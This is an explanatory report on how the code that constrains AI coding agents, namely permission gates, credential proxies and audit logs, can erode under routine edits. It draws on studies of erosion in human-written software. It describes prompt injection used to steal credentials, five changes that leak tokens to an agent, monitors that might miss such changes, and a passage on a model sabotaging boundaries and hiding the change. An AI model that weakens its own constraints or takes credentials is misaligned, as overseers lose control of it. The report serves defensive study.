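# Architecture erosion in AI safety code maintained by AI coding agents

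## What does it mean for AI to maintain the code that constrains AI?

Architecture erosion is the growing gap between a software system's intended structure and the actual structure of its code as changes accumulate. The term dates from 1992, but it is now relevant to a newer kind of program, the software that constrains AI coding agents. These agents are AI systems that read a repository (the collection of files that make up a program), edit files and run commands to complete a software task. The companies that build them also use them. The programs that constrain the agents check permissions, block access to parts of the computer, protect passwords and keep logs. They need maintenance like any other software, and AI now writes much of the new code at the leading AI companies.

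A coding agent may well edit the code that constrains coding agents during routine work, such as fixing a reported bug. No known study directly measures how well these safety constraints survive many such edits, so the evidence has to come from research on software in general, controlled experiments with agents, and a few documented cases.

### The parts of a harness

A language model only produces text. The harness is the program around it that passes it tasks, runs its tool calls and limits them. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small coding agent built for teaching and research, whose harness has a central loop of 18 lines of code. On each pass, the harness sends the model the task and the history so far. The model replies with a tool call, such as reading a file, searching for a phrase or running the tests. The harness runs the tool, adds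 the output to the history and repeats the loop until the model sends a request to finish or the loop reaches its maximum number of passes. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and reports that they offered their models between zero and 37 tools. Every agent that gave its model any autonomy let it read, search, edit and execute code.

Executing code gives an agent broad power, which several parts of a harness limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a documented example of each. The permission gate is the code between the model's request and the action. In Manual mode, the agent starts with read-only permissions and needs the user's approval to edit a file or run most commands. In auto mode, a separate model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. A policy file lists what the gate should allow and deny. A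 deny rule in Claude Code matches a command as written, so it can block a named download program. Limiting network access regardless of how a command is worded requires a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a running command can reach.

Claude Code in Manual mode asks before its file tools write outside the folder where the user started it. Anthropic warns that this boundary is only a prompt. It does not sandbox shell commands, so one that the user has approved can still write anywhere the user's account can.

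A credential store holds the passwords, keys and tokens that let one program act on another. Claude Code keeps them in the Keychain on Apple computers and, on Linux, in a file that only its owner's account can read. Credential isolation is stricter because it lets an agent make authorised requests without being able to read the credentials they use. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, for instance, a proxy outside the agent's virtual machine attaches the GitHub credential. The audit log records what the agent did.

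Written instructions are a weaker limit, because they work only to the extent that the model follows them. Valente noticed that the model in Ark sometimes proposed changes to files it had never read, and added a sentence about this to the system prompt, the instructions sent to the model with every request. Many projects keep similar instructions in a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent loads at the start of a session.

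### Modules and the rules between them

Programmers split any sizeable program into modules, which are files or groups of files that each do one job. A module imports another with a line near the top of the file, and can then call the other module's functions. If module A imports module B, A depends on B, and a change to B can break A. Designers usually want fewer of these dependencies than the programming language permits. For example, a Python name that begins with an underscore is by convention internal to its module, but Python still lets other modules import it.

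A module boundary is a rule about which parts of a program may use, read or change another part. A dependency rule is a module boundary that limits imports, for example by forbidding one part to import another or by allowing only certain parts to import it. A safety boundary is a module boundary whose failure would give an AI system access or power it is not meant to have.

Take a small agent service, invented for illustration, with four modules. The module `planner` calls the model and runs its tools. `broker` holds credentials and makes authorised requests. `policy` decides which actions may go ahead, and `audit` records them. The designers have set four rules:

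- Only `broker` reads credentials.
- `planner` never imports `broker`'s internals.
- `planner` cannot write to `policy`.
- Modules can only append to `audit`; none may edit or delete an entry.

Suppose the model tries to post a comment on a bug report. `planner` calls `policy` to check that this is allowed, then passes the request to `broker`, which attaches the access token and sends it. This adds a line to `audit`. `planner` receives the website's reply but never handles the token.

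All four rules are safety boundaries, but they differ in how visible they are in the source code. An import line is enough to show that `planner` uses `broker`'s internals. It doesn't show whether `planner` writes to `policy`, because `planner` has to import `policy` anyway to request permission. The append-only rule governs what happens to stored records while the program runs, and a violation may involve no import.

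### Erosion and drift

The four rules belong to the intended architecture, the structure that the designers want. The implemented architecture is what the code does on a given day. *Understanding software architecture erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021), a review of 73 studies, adds that "intended" refers to what the designers currently want, even if the original documents differ. If the owners of the example service decide that a fifth module should also read credentials, and change the rule, the result may be unwise but it is not erosion.

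In *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, Perry and Wolf (1992) started this literature by distinguishing two reasons systems grow brittle as they evolve. Architectural erosion, which they compare to removing load-bearing walls, is "due to violations of the architecture". Architectural drift is "due to insensitivity about the architecture". Drift breaks no rule, but it makes a system incoherent and hard to adapt, and it obscures the architecture, which makes later violations much easier.

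The `audit` module shows how drift can lead to a violation. A first change records the agent's file edits through `audit`, as designed. A second also sends them to a general debugging log, because that log was already open in the file, and a third starts a separate log for network requests. All four rules still hold, so this is drift. Then the disk fills up. Whoever is assigned to free space finds three logs with overlapping contents and no sign of which one is the protected record, and adds a routine that deletes everything older than thirty days from all of them. The routine does exactly what the ticket asked for, but it is a violation, a specific piece of code that breaks a stated module boundary.

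Later authors have used the word erosion more broadly. Li and colleagues' definition covers both architecture that violates the intended structure and architecture that has become resistant to change, which includes much of what Perry and Wolf called drift. The broader usage affects how to read the evidence, because researchers measure the two differently. A conformance check is an automated test of whether code follows its stated architecture, so it requires that someone has stated one. Where nobody has, researchers count architectural smells, which are structural patterns linked to poor design. One example is a dependency cycle, in which A imports B and B imports A, either directly or through other modules. A smell count can rise while every safety boundary in the example service holds, and it might not change when `planner` gains a single new import from `broker`'s internals.

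Li and colleagues also reserve the word "erosion" for a declining trend and exclude a temporary violation that lasts one or two versions. That is sensible for most software but less so for safety boundaries, where each violation counts whatever the trend. If `planner` can read a token for one release, a model has had access to the token, and fixing the code in the next release does not undo that. Their review also describes an incubation period, in which a system may perform well for a long time on a structure that has already decayed. This applies to safety code too, so good performance is poor evidence that the boundaries are intact.

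### Why the limiting code keeps changing

A harness needs maintenance for as long as it is in use. Every new tool needs an entry in `policy`. When an outside service changes its login procedure, `broker` stops working until someone updates it. Users complain about too many permission prompts, an operating system update breaks the sandbox, and the log format lacks a field that the auditors want.

Ark gives a rough idea of the mix of changes. Another coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, wrote almost all of it, and Valente reviewed everything before it went in. Of the project's 150 commits (recorded changes), 37% were refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Documentation took 32%, new features 13% and bug fixes 7%. Ark is a teaching tool of 1,471 lines whose author wanted readable code, so the refactoring share is probably higher than in a commercial product. Refactoring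 is still the kind of change to watch here, because it deliberately moves code between modules, and tests that check behaviour will still pass if code ends up in the wrong module but behaves the same. Ark's 50 tests, which Codex also generated, execute every line of its source, but they could reach the same 100% coverage if `planner` read tokens directly from `broker`.

### How much of the code AI writes, and how much people steer

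By June 2026 Claude was generating more than 80% of the new production code that Anthropic merged, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026). That share doesn't show who was directing the work. In September Anthropic published a measure that addresses this more directly. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The figure was under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the same release. In August more than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic built the measure from about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and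 a separate Claude model assigned the grades, which is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more modest findings for Google DeepMind. It reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components are being automated while humans remain involved.

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the use of Codex at OpenAI is nearly universal and that the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much model output in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding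 Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Estimated success also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development", as quoted in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

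These figures measure different things, so they cannot be ranked against each other. None of them separates safety code from other code, so we cannot tell from them whether a company keeps its permission gates and credential stores under tighter human control than its other software.

Human steering also has to cover a great deal of output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agent hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours six to one by August 2026, and describes human attention as the bottleneck. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Automated monitors cover some of the gap. According to IT之家, one monitor at Anthropic blocked about one in every 47,000 agent actions in August. Another flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further analysis, of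 which about 50 reach a human reviewer. The blocking monitor looks for dangerous operations, so it would probably not catch a tidy refactoring that happens to move a credential read out of `broker`.

### Accident and sabotage

All of this assumes that the agent is trying to do the job it was given. Li and colleagues distinguish unintentional erosion, where a developer breaks a rule without noticing, from intentional erosion, where a developer knowingly takes a shortcut for a short-term gain. Both count as accidents here because nobody wants the boundary gone. In sabotage, a model weakens a boundary to get the access that the boundary denies it, and perhaps hides the change. The resulting code can be identical to an accident, down to the same import line in `planner`. Researchers can estimate the rate of accidents from a large sample of ordinary changes, and a conformance check that catches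 most careless imports is worth having. But a saboteur would look for the violation that the check misses, so a good catch rate on accidents offers little reassurance about sabotage. A boundary that has already eroded by accident also leaves a saboteur with less to break.

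## How is an agent kept apart from credentials, and how can ordinary changes undo that?

Managed Agents is a hosted service that runs long agent tasks for Anthropic's customers. In April 2026, Anthropic described the service's design and explained why it had abandoned an earlier version, which kept credentials next to the code that the model wrote.

### The first version

A container is a packaged environment that separates a running program and its files from the rest of the machine. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the company first put the harness, the session log and the sandbox into a single container. This let the agent edit files directly and meant engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services.

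It also put credentials within reach of any code that Claude wrote. Programs often receive passwords and keys through environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. An attacker only needed to get Claude to read its own environment variables through a prompt injection (text that a model mistakes for instructions, planted in a web page, for example). With the stolen credentials, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

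Anthropic's engineers moved the tokens to where code in the sandbox cannot reach them, instead of issuing tokens that permit less. Anthropic thought limiting the tokens was insufficient, because that relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable.

### Harness, sandbox and session log

The new version separates the sandbox, the harness and the session log. The sandbox is a disposable container in which Claude runs code and edits files. The harness runs outside the sandbox and calls it like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. The session log is an append-only record of events, stored outside both. If a sandbox stops working, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude and can start another sandbox. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

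The split was meant to improve reliability and speed as well as security. In the old design, the whole session was lost if its container failed, and every session had to wait for a container to start, even if it never ran any code. After the split, the median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%. These gains probably help protect the boundary, since merging the parts again would also make the system slower and less reliable.

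### One request, step by step

Suppose an agent has to comment on a bug report on GitHub. It does this through a tool that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The customer has already stored a GitHub token in a vault, Anthropic's term for a user's collection of credentials. The customer specifies that vault when starting the session.

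| Step | What happens | Who can read the GitHub token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude replies to the harness with a tool call that contains the comment | Nobody; the vault holds it in encrypted form |
| 2 | The call goes to a dedicated proxy with a different token, which identifies the session | Still nobody |
| 3 | The proxy uses the session's token to fetch the GitHub token from the vault, and decrypts it | The proxy |
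| 4 | The proxy sends the comment to GitHub's service with the GitHub token attached | The proxy and GitHub |
| 5 | The reply travels back to the harness and Claude, and the session log records it | The proxy and GitHub, unless the reply itself contains a credential |

The harness never has the GitHub token, so a fault in the harness cannot reveal it. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), fetching a credential also requires a signed request, so network access to the vault is not enough to get one.

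Git, the program that uploads and downloads code, is a harder case because it runs inside the sandbox. According to a developer reference for the service, *Managed Agents*, the token never enters the container, and a proxy on Anthropic's side adds it to git traffic after the traffic leaves. Anthropic's April account is less clear. It says that the service uses the repository's token to make the first copy and then wires it into the local git settings, which could suggest that the token sits in the sandbox.

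### OpenAI's placeholders

Many command-line programs expect a key in an environment variable, so OpenAI gives them a placeholder. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes hosted containers whose outgoing traffic all passes through a proxy. The model and the container have access only to placeholders, and the proxy inserts the real secret when a request is going to an approved destination.

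In an example from OpenAI's Agents API documentation, the sandbox has a variable called `GITHUB_TOKEN` that holds a placeholder. The agent runs a command that copies this value into the web request header identifying the sender. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token before the request reaches GitHub. If the agent prints the variable, it gets the placeholder.

Anthropic's vaults now offer the same arrangement for environment variables (Anthropic, *Authenticate with vaults*). *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes it for agents on Google's Gemini API.

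When the sandbox holds only a placeholder, code running there can't compute anything with the real secret. For instance, Amazon's cloud services require a signature calculated from the key, and a signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid. For such cases, OpenAI advises developers to keep the credential in their own application and give the agent a function that performs the operation.

Customers who run the sandbox themselves have to do more to keep credentials away from the agent. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a self-hosted option in which the agent loop stays on Anthropic's machines while tools run on the customer's. The customer can run its own proxy to substitute the credentials, or use a provider such as Vercel, whose firewall adds them at the edge of the network. OpenAI's placeholder system works only in sandboxes that OpenAI hosts.

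### What credential isolation means exactly

Credential isolation depends on where data can flow. A system can be drawn as a diagram of every place that holds data, including program variables, files, environment variables, logs and network messages, with arrows showing where data can pass from one place to another. Credentials are isolated if no route along the arrows can carry a usable credential from its store to anything that the model, or code the model writes, can read.

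One way to test whether the agent is isolated from the GitHub token is to imagine replacing the token with another that has the same permissions. If isolation holds, nothing the agent can read will change. The test is slightly too strict, because a cryptographic signature made with the token would change without revealing the token, but it covers leaks by any route.

Some services exchange a long-lived secret for a temporary token. The proxy substitutes secrets only in outgoing traffic, so the token arrives in the sandbox in readable form, as Anthropic warns. The agent then holds a usable credential, even though the original secret is still safe. Anthropic advises doing the exchange outside the sandbox and putting the resulting token in the vault.

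Isolation requires a correct import graph (a map of which modules import which), because if `planner` can import the function that reads credentials, it can call that function. A correct import graph is not sufficient, though, because data also moves without imports, through environment variables, files, logs and replies from other services.

Isolation also doesn't limit what an agent does with the requests it can make. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) points out that an agent with no secrets could still flood a project with pointless bug reports. GitHub's agent service therefore holds back everything the agent tries to write until the agent has finished, then filters it. The service can also cap the number of proposed code changes, for example at three per run.

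### Five reasonable changes that break it

In the example service, assume that `planner`, `broker`, `policy` and `audit` run as one program, that `broker` reads its GitHub token from an environment variable, and that the agent can read files in the project folder. Each change below solves a real problem, and a person or a coding agent could easily make it.

Users complain that comments fail with a vague error when a token has expired. The developer on the ticket imports `broker`'s internal `read_token` function into `planner`, so that `planner` can check the expiry date first and show a helpful message. The import breaks two rules, because `planner` now uses `broker`'s internals and reads a credential. The tests pass because comments still go out and the new message appears when it should. No test checks what else `planner` has in memory. If a later change sends `planner`'s variables to the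 model in an error report, the token will be included.

A tidying-up change can have the same effect less visibly. Say the service has a module called `common`, which every other module imports for small jobs such as formatting dates. While collecting the functions that load settings, someone makes `common` re-export `broker`'s credential reader, so other modules can now import that function from `common`. `broker` is no longer the only module that can read credentials, but `planner`'s file doesn't show this because its import lines still don't mention `broker`. The tests pass because the function still returns the same values. The leak may come weeks later, when `planner` calls what appears to be an ordinary shared helper.

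Then users want the agent to run their test suite, so `planner` gets a tool that starts shell commands. By default, a new process receives a copy of the environment variables of the program that started it. Every command therefore gets the GitHub token, and one that prints its environment shows the token to the model. The token has bypassed `broker` without any new import between the modules. Functional tests rarely catch this, because an extra variable is much less likely than a missing one to change what a command does.

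According to an OpenAI code change from May 2025, Codex had been passing its own environment, including the key it uses to reach OpenAI's models, to the shell commands that the model ran. The fix passed on only a short core list of variables and dropped any whose name contained KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. Clearing the environment first, the most intuitive way to write the fix, made existing sandbox tests fail, so the developer updated the variables one at a time instead.

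That August, *feat* (Bolin, 2025), another change to Codex, made the full environment the default again, on the grounds that the short list had been "too clever". The name filter stayed on, and OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* showed the same defaults in May 2026. The filter still removes `OPENAI_API_KEY`, but it checks only names, so it would let through a variable called `DATABASE_URL` even if the address contained a password. The wider default isn't erosion, because the owners chose it, but keeping credentials from the agent now depends more on the name filter.

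A debugging log can leak a token without breaking any of the example's four rules. Suppose GitHub begins to reject some comments, and to find out why, a maintainer adds a line to `broker` that writes each failed request, headers included, to a log file in the project folder. The headers contain the token, and the agent can open the file. It may well do so if someone asks it to investigate the failures. `broker` is still the only module that reads credentials from their source, no import has changed, and the new line touches neither `policy` nor `audit`. But the token is now in a file that the agent can read, and none of the rules forbids that. Tests usually check what a function returns, not what it logs. They also tend to use a fake token, so a developer who read the test log would see nothing alarming. GitHub lists workflow logs and configuration files among the places where a compromised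 agent could find secrets.

The fifth change lets the people who run the service add tools without editing `planner`. They list the tools in a settings file, and `planner` loads each one by name when it starts. Months later, somebody adds a line naming a component inside `broker` to get a tool that shows which accounts are connected. `planner` now loads `broker`'s internals, which breaks the second rule, and if the account records include tokens, the model receives those too. No source file changed, and the tests still pass because they use their own settings file, which lists a few harmless tools.

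Configuration can move credentials in hosted services too. In GitHub's system, it determines which tokens go into which containers, and GitHub's *Security Architecture* names misconfiguration and overly permissive settings as sources of security violations. In Anthropic's vaults, one setting controls whether the proxy may insert a secret only for listed hosts or for any host the sandbox can reach. Anthropic notes that with the second option, only the sandbox's network policy limits where the secret can go.

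A check on import lines would catch the direct import, but several of the other changes show little in those lines for it to detect. Separate services also limit what these changes can expose. In the Managed Agents harness, the direct import and the re-export would expose no credentials, because the harness has none to read. The proxy does handle credentials, so a debugging line there could still copy a token into a log.

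### Why one violation can be enough

By comparison, an ordinary layering rule might be that the code that draws the screen must not query the database directly. If a program already breaks that rule in forty places, a forty-first adds one more place to edit when the database changes. The extra work grows roughly with the number of violations, and a team can reasonably decide to accept some of them.

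Credential isolation requires every route to be closed, so the first open route ends it and a second matters much less. If each change to the code has a small, independent probability *p* of opening a route, and nobody closes any, the probability that isolation survives *n* changes is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an invented *p* of one in a thousand, that is about 37% for a thousand changes. At the same rate, a thousand changes would add one violation of the layering rule on average, and hardly anyone would notice. A total count of violations is therefore as poor a guide to safety as a count of smells.

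An open route doesn't always lead to a stolen token. A token in `planner`'s memory reaches the model only if other code passes it on, and network limits can make it harder to send a token out. Those limits offer only partial protection, because an agent usually has some legitimate way to publish text. GitHub warns that an agent under an attacker's control could hide secrets in public bug reports or comments, and its service scans for secrets before posting anything.

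If a token leaks, someone has to cancel it with the service that issued it. Deleting the token from a vault does not cancel it, as OpenAI points out, and does not stop a session that is already running.

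## How fast did module boundaries decay in software written by people?

The one-in-a-thousand risk per change used above was made up, and research on human-written software rarely measured anything that could replace it. Researchers have studied erosion for more than thirty years, but most recorded how hard code became to change or how tangled its dependencies were, and few counted broken rules over time. Their results suggest that structure usually decays slowly, with occasional sudden losses, and that teams repair some of the damage, but more slowly than it accumulates.

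### What the literature covers

The mapping study by Li and colleagues gives the widest view, covering 73 studies published from 2006 to May 2019. Of these, 24 describe symptoms of erosion. Seventeen of those mention structural problems such as dependency cycles, and ten mention broken design rules. A few mention falling quality, such as a high defect rate, or growing resistance to change, as when one small edit forces many others elsewhere. Li and colleagues suspect that structural problems get the most attention partly because tools can find them easily.

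Forty-seven of the studies report causes of erosion, which Li and colleagues sort into 13 groups. The technical causes include ill-fitting changes, shortcuts that a team means to fix later, and growing complexity. The non-technical ones include lost knowledge, misunderstanding of the design and poor communication. Changing requirements count as both. The causes also reinforce each other, since a more complex system is harder to understand, and people who misunderstand a design are more likely to break it. Li and colleagues conclude that change is the root cause of erosion.

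These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, so they are a poor guide to how often each cause occurs. Academics without industrial co-authors wrote 60 of the 73 studies. Li and colleagues found few company case studies of the causes and consequences of erosion, and little testing of which symptoms best indicate it.

The most common example in the literature is Netscape's browser, a program of more than two million lines. Netscape's engineers spent six months establishing that its layers had eroded beyond repair, and then two years rebuilding it. This extreme case shows how severe erosion can become, but not how quickly it usually happens.

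### Fifteen years of a telephone switch

In *Does Code Decay?*, Eick, Graves and colleagues (2001) studied the full change history of the software for a telephone switching system, which more than 10,000 developers had built over some fifteen years. They called code decayed if it was harder to change than it should be, judging by the cost of a change, the time it took and the quality of the result. This definition doesn't require anyone to state the intended architecture, and they did not count violations of it.

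The study covered one subsystem of about 100 modules and 2,500 files, which had received roughly 27,000 changes. Its clearest result was that the share of changes touching more than one file rose from a low of under 2% in 1989 to more than 5% in 1996. The rise was statistically significant but slow, at roughly half a percentage point a year, and about 19 in 20 changes still touched only one file in 1996.

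A change can touch two files without leaving its module, so Eick and colleagues also looked at which modules changed together. They drew a map that placed two modules close to each other if developers had often altered both in the same change. The strength of the link between modules *a* and *b* was

*w*(*a*, *b*) = *n*<sub>*ab*</sub> / (*n*<sub>*a*</sub> × *n*<sub>*b*</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

where *n*<sub>*ab*</sub> is the number of changes that touched both modules, and *n*<sub>*a*</sub> and *n*<sub>*b*</sub> are the numbers that touched each. At the end of 1988 the map showed two distinct clusters, and a module in one cluster seldom changed together with a module in the other. To measure how separate they were, Eick and colleagues divided the distance between the clusters' centres by a measure of how spread out the clusters were. The result was 6.43 in 1988, 3.77 in 1989 and 3.56 in 1996,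 by which time the clusters were no longer visible on the map.

More than nine-tenths of that fall happened in one year, so an estimate of the rate of decay based on the following seven years would have missed nearly all of it. Eick and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the number of changes. If every count doubles, the strength of each link rises by about 41%, so maps from different years are not strictly comparable. They add that the subsystem was growing, which could explain part of both trends.

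Eick and colleagues did not find that the decay led to more faults. The best predictor of faults in a module was its history of large, recent changes, and a change's contribution to the prediction fell by about half each year. Once the model included the size and date of changes, adding the module's size, complexity or number of developers did not improve the prediction. Changes that also touched many other modules did not predict extra faults either. Eick and colleagues think it more likely that the size of a change, which tends to increase with its spread, hid the effect of spread than that the loss of modularity was harmless.

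Eick and colleagues had data on working hours for only 54 features, and among these, features that touched more files took more effort. As part of the same research project, Graves and Mockus (1998) found in *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases* that changes to one system became 20% harder each year. If that compounds, the effort needed for a given change doubles in a little under four years. Even so, Eick and colleagues saw no dramatic, widespread decay. The switch was a successful product and its developers could still add features, but that doesn't show how many of its module boundaries, if any, were broken.

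### Smells in open-source and industrial code

Later researchers had many more systems to compare but usually no statement of what the designers wanted. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Change in Open-Source Software Systems*, Le, Behnamghader and colleagues (2015) examined several hundred versions of 14 programs and noted how little data existed on the kinds of architectural change that may lead to decay. A team may also reorganise a program to improve it, so Le and colleagues' later work looked for architectural smells and treated them as symptoms of erosion, as Li, Liang and Avgeriou (2023) describe in *Warnings*.

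Architectural smells tend to last. According to Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Sas and colleagues found that smells persist, compound and resist removal, and Gnoyke and colleagues confirmed the pattern across 485 releases of 14 open-source systems. Most of the evidence comes from open-source Java programs, so Sas, Avgeriou and Uyumaz (2022) carried out a case study in industry, in *On the evolution and impact of architectural smells*.

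There is also evidence that smells matter to maintainers. In *Architectural Decay as Predictor of Issue- and Change-Proneness*, Schmitt Laser, Medvidovic and colleagues (2021) used the smells in 10 open-source systems to predict which parts would later have more reported issues and need more changes. They report that the predictions were accurate.

None of this shows how often boundaries were broken, because smells are only a proxy for erosion, as Larsen and Moghaddam note. How long a smell lasts doesn't show how fast boundaries decay either, since a program can keep the same dependency cycle for ten years and gain no others.

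### Counting broken rules directly

*Erosão Arquitetural em Perspectiva*, a doctoral thesis (Monteiro, 2014), comes closest to measuring what matters for a safety boundary. Monteiro studied four open-source Java programs: Ant, which automates software builds; ArgoUML, a diagram editor; Lucene, a search library; and SweetHome3D, an interior design program. He took each program's intended module structure from the project's documentation and compared it with the code every two weeks for nine months. A violation was a forbidden dependency between two named pieces of code, such as a method in one module calling a method in another.

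He followed more than 3,000 violations. Developers on all four projects removed some of them, but some of those later came back. Few new ones appeared in most two-week periods, but the number still grew in the long run. On average, only 5% to 11% of a program's classes (the units into which Java code is divided) contained any violations.

As in the telephone switch, much of the change came in bursts. In two weeks, Lucene's developers added 26 classes that called a module they were not supposed to use, creating 42 violations. In ArgoUML, a developer moved code to a new directory and introduced a batch of forbidden dependencies. The count fell two weeks later, after people who knew the design made deliberate repairs. One moved a progress monitor out of the user interface, where he said it did not belong, and someone removed a dependency cycle.

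Some of the violations counted as fixed had only moved. Monteiro identified each violation by the names of the code at both ends, so when Ant's developers deleted a class and moved its code into another one, the old violations counted as fixed and the same forbidden calls counted as new. Something similar happened in SweetHome3D. The net total is therefore more reliable than the number of fixes, and in code that is refactored often, this method is likely to overcount both fixes and new violations.

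The table compares what each measure would show if the example service's `planner` began reading a token that only `broker` should read.

| Measure | Used by | Needs stated rules? | Would it register the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files touched per change | Eick and colleagues | No | Only as one more change that touches several files, if it does |
| Modules changed together | Eick and colleagues | No | Only if developers then often had to alter both modules at once |
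| Architectural smells | Sas and colleagues | No | Only if the new dependency completed a cycle or another known pattern |
| Forbidden dependencies | Monteiro | Yes | Yes, if `planner` calls `broker`'s code; no, if the token arrives through a log or an environment variable |

Even Monteiro's results can't be used to calculate the probability that a given change will break a boundary. He sampled the code every two weeks rather than at every change, and one carelessly written class can produce dozens of violations. His models of the intended structure were also incomplete, and nine months is a short time in the life of these programs.

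Other studies examined systems at a single point in time. Monteiro describes work by Feilkas and colleagues on three industrial systems, in which between 9% and 19% of all dependencies broke the documented architecture. A meaningful share of these violations came from deficient documentation, so at least some were errors in the document rather than the code. A single snapshot also cannot show how quickly the violations accumulated.

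### What happens after someone finds a violation

People often leave a violation in place after finding it. Buckley, Ali and colleagues (2015), in *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation*, studied professional architects who used a tool that compares code with a model of its intended structure. Four months later, fewer than half of the violations the tool had detected were gone, according to Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*. The architects often changed the model instead of the code.

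Changing the architecture model can be the right decision, since Feilkas and colleagues found faulty documents in the systems they studied. But it also lowers the count of violations without changing what the program does. Suppose a check reports that `planner` imports `broker`'s internals, and an architect adds that dependency to the allowed list. The check now passes, and strictly speaking there is no longer any erosion, but `planner` can still read the token. A falling count is therefore reassuring for a safety boundary only if someone has recorded how many violations were resolved by changing the code and how many by changing the rule.

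Developers can also leave a violation in place because they fear breaking something. Monteiro describes a study by Rosik and colleagues in which the developers of a commercial system received regular reports of violations while they were building it. They left some violations in place, usually because removing them meant risky restructuring.

Repair seems to be much more common before a project accepts a change. Li, Liang and Avgeriou studied code review, the stage at which other developers comment on a proposed change. They searched seven years of comments from four projects: Nova and Neutron, which are parts of the OpenStack cloud software, and Qt Base and Qt Creator, which are tools for building applications. They read the 21,583 comments that contained keywords such as "violate" and "layer", and judged that 606 pointed out a violation of the architecture.

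The projects accepted 461 of the changes that drew these comments. Developers reworked the code first in 358 cases and deleted the offending part in 59. The other 44, just under 10%, went in unchanged. Old violations can make new ones easier. One reviewer let a breach of the requirements pass because "this was already violated by existing code", and suggested handling it separately.

The repair rate was about 90% at review and less than half after four months, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The review sample contains only problems that a reviewer noticed and described in the expected words, and many of them were design inconsistencies unrelated to forbidden dependencies. A higher repair rate at review still makes sense, because before a change is merged, its author remembers how it works and no other code relies on it yet.

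Melo and colleagues (2016) surveyed 395 developers and found that architecture documents were mostly incomplete, informal and out of date, according to a summary by Ghimire and Damian. Developers seldom checked code against the documents, and automated checks were rarer still. Researchers could count violations only in projects where someone had written down the rules, so those projects are probably better maintained than average.

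### Do security boundaries decay differently?

Violations of security boundaries might last longer than ordinary ones, because they may not inconvenience the developers who cause them. An ordinary violation makes the next change take longer, but if `planner` can read a token, the developers' work gets slightly easier, and nothing prompts them to remove the access until someone misuses it. On the other hand, developers might fix security violations sooner, because security code often has designated owners and stricter review, outsiders look for holes in it, and a reported hole gets more urgent attention than a layering violation would.

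The research described here cannot settle the matter. Only one of the 73 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed lists reduced security as a consequence of erosion, while nine list code that is harder to modify. Most research in the field has studied maintenance effort, and a boundary can fail without increasing that effort.

In one of Eick and colleagues' models of faults in the telephone switch's software, code a year older than otherwise similar code had only about two-thirds as many faults. If the same holds for security code, a permission gate that nobody touches should become more trustworthy with age. The gate in an agent's harness doesn't get that benefit, because every new tool needs an entry in it. The evidence from the switch is indirect, though, because the study counted faults of every kind, and a dropped call is easier to notice than excess access.

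Reviewers sometimes defended isolation rules during code review. In one comment that Li, Liang and Avgeriou quote, a reviewer noticed that a change seemed to require a call from OpenStack's compute service up to a central database, which would break the project's isolation rules, and asked whether there was a workaround. Another reviewer opposed a change because it made a call across layers that were meant to stay separate, and said where the fix belonged. Both reviewers knew the relevant rule and recognised the breach from the code. The comments don't show how many similar changes were accepted because the reviewer didn't know the rule.

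Some tools are designed to supply that knowledge. Li and colleagues' review includes Archie, an add-on for the Eclipse programming environment that links design decisions to the code that implements them, so developers can see when a change affects a sensitive area. With such a link, someone about to tidy up `broker` could see that its odd structure is there to protect credentials.

A forbidden dependency that gives access to a live credential could remain for months if it were repaired at the pace seen in Buckley and colleagues' study. Teams presumably fix known credential leaks faster, but they first have to recognise them, and the dangerous dependency may look like all the others on a list of several hundred.

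### Which causes should carry over to coding agents

Unforeseen requirements should erode code maintained by agents in almost the same way as code maintained by people. The designers of the telephone switch assumed that each subscriber's phone stayed in one place. Mobile phones broke that assumption, so the changes to support them went against the original design however skilled the programmer was. A coding agent would face the same problem if an agent service's `broker` was built to hold one user's credentials and the company then wanted a single agent to serve a whole team.

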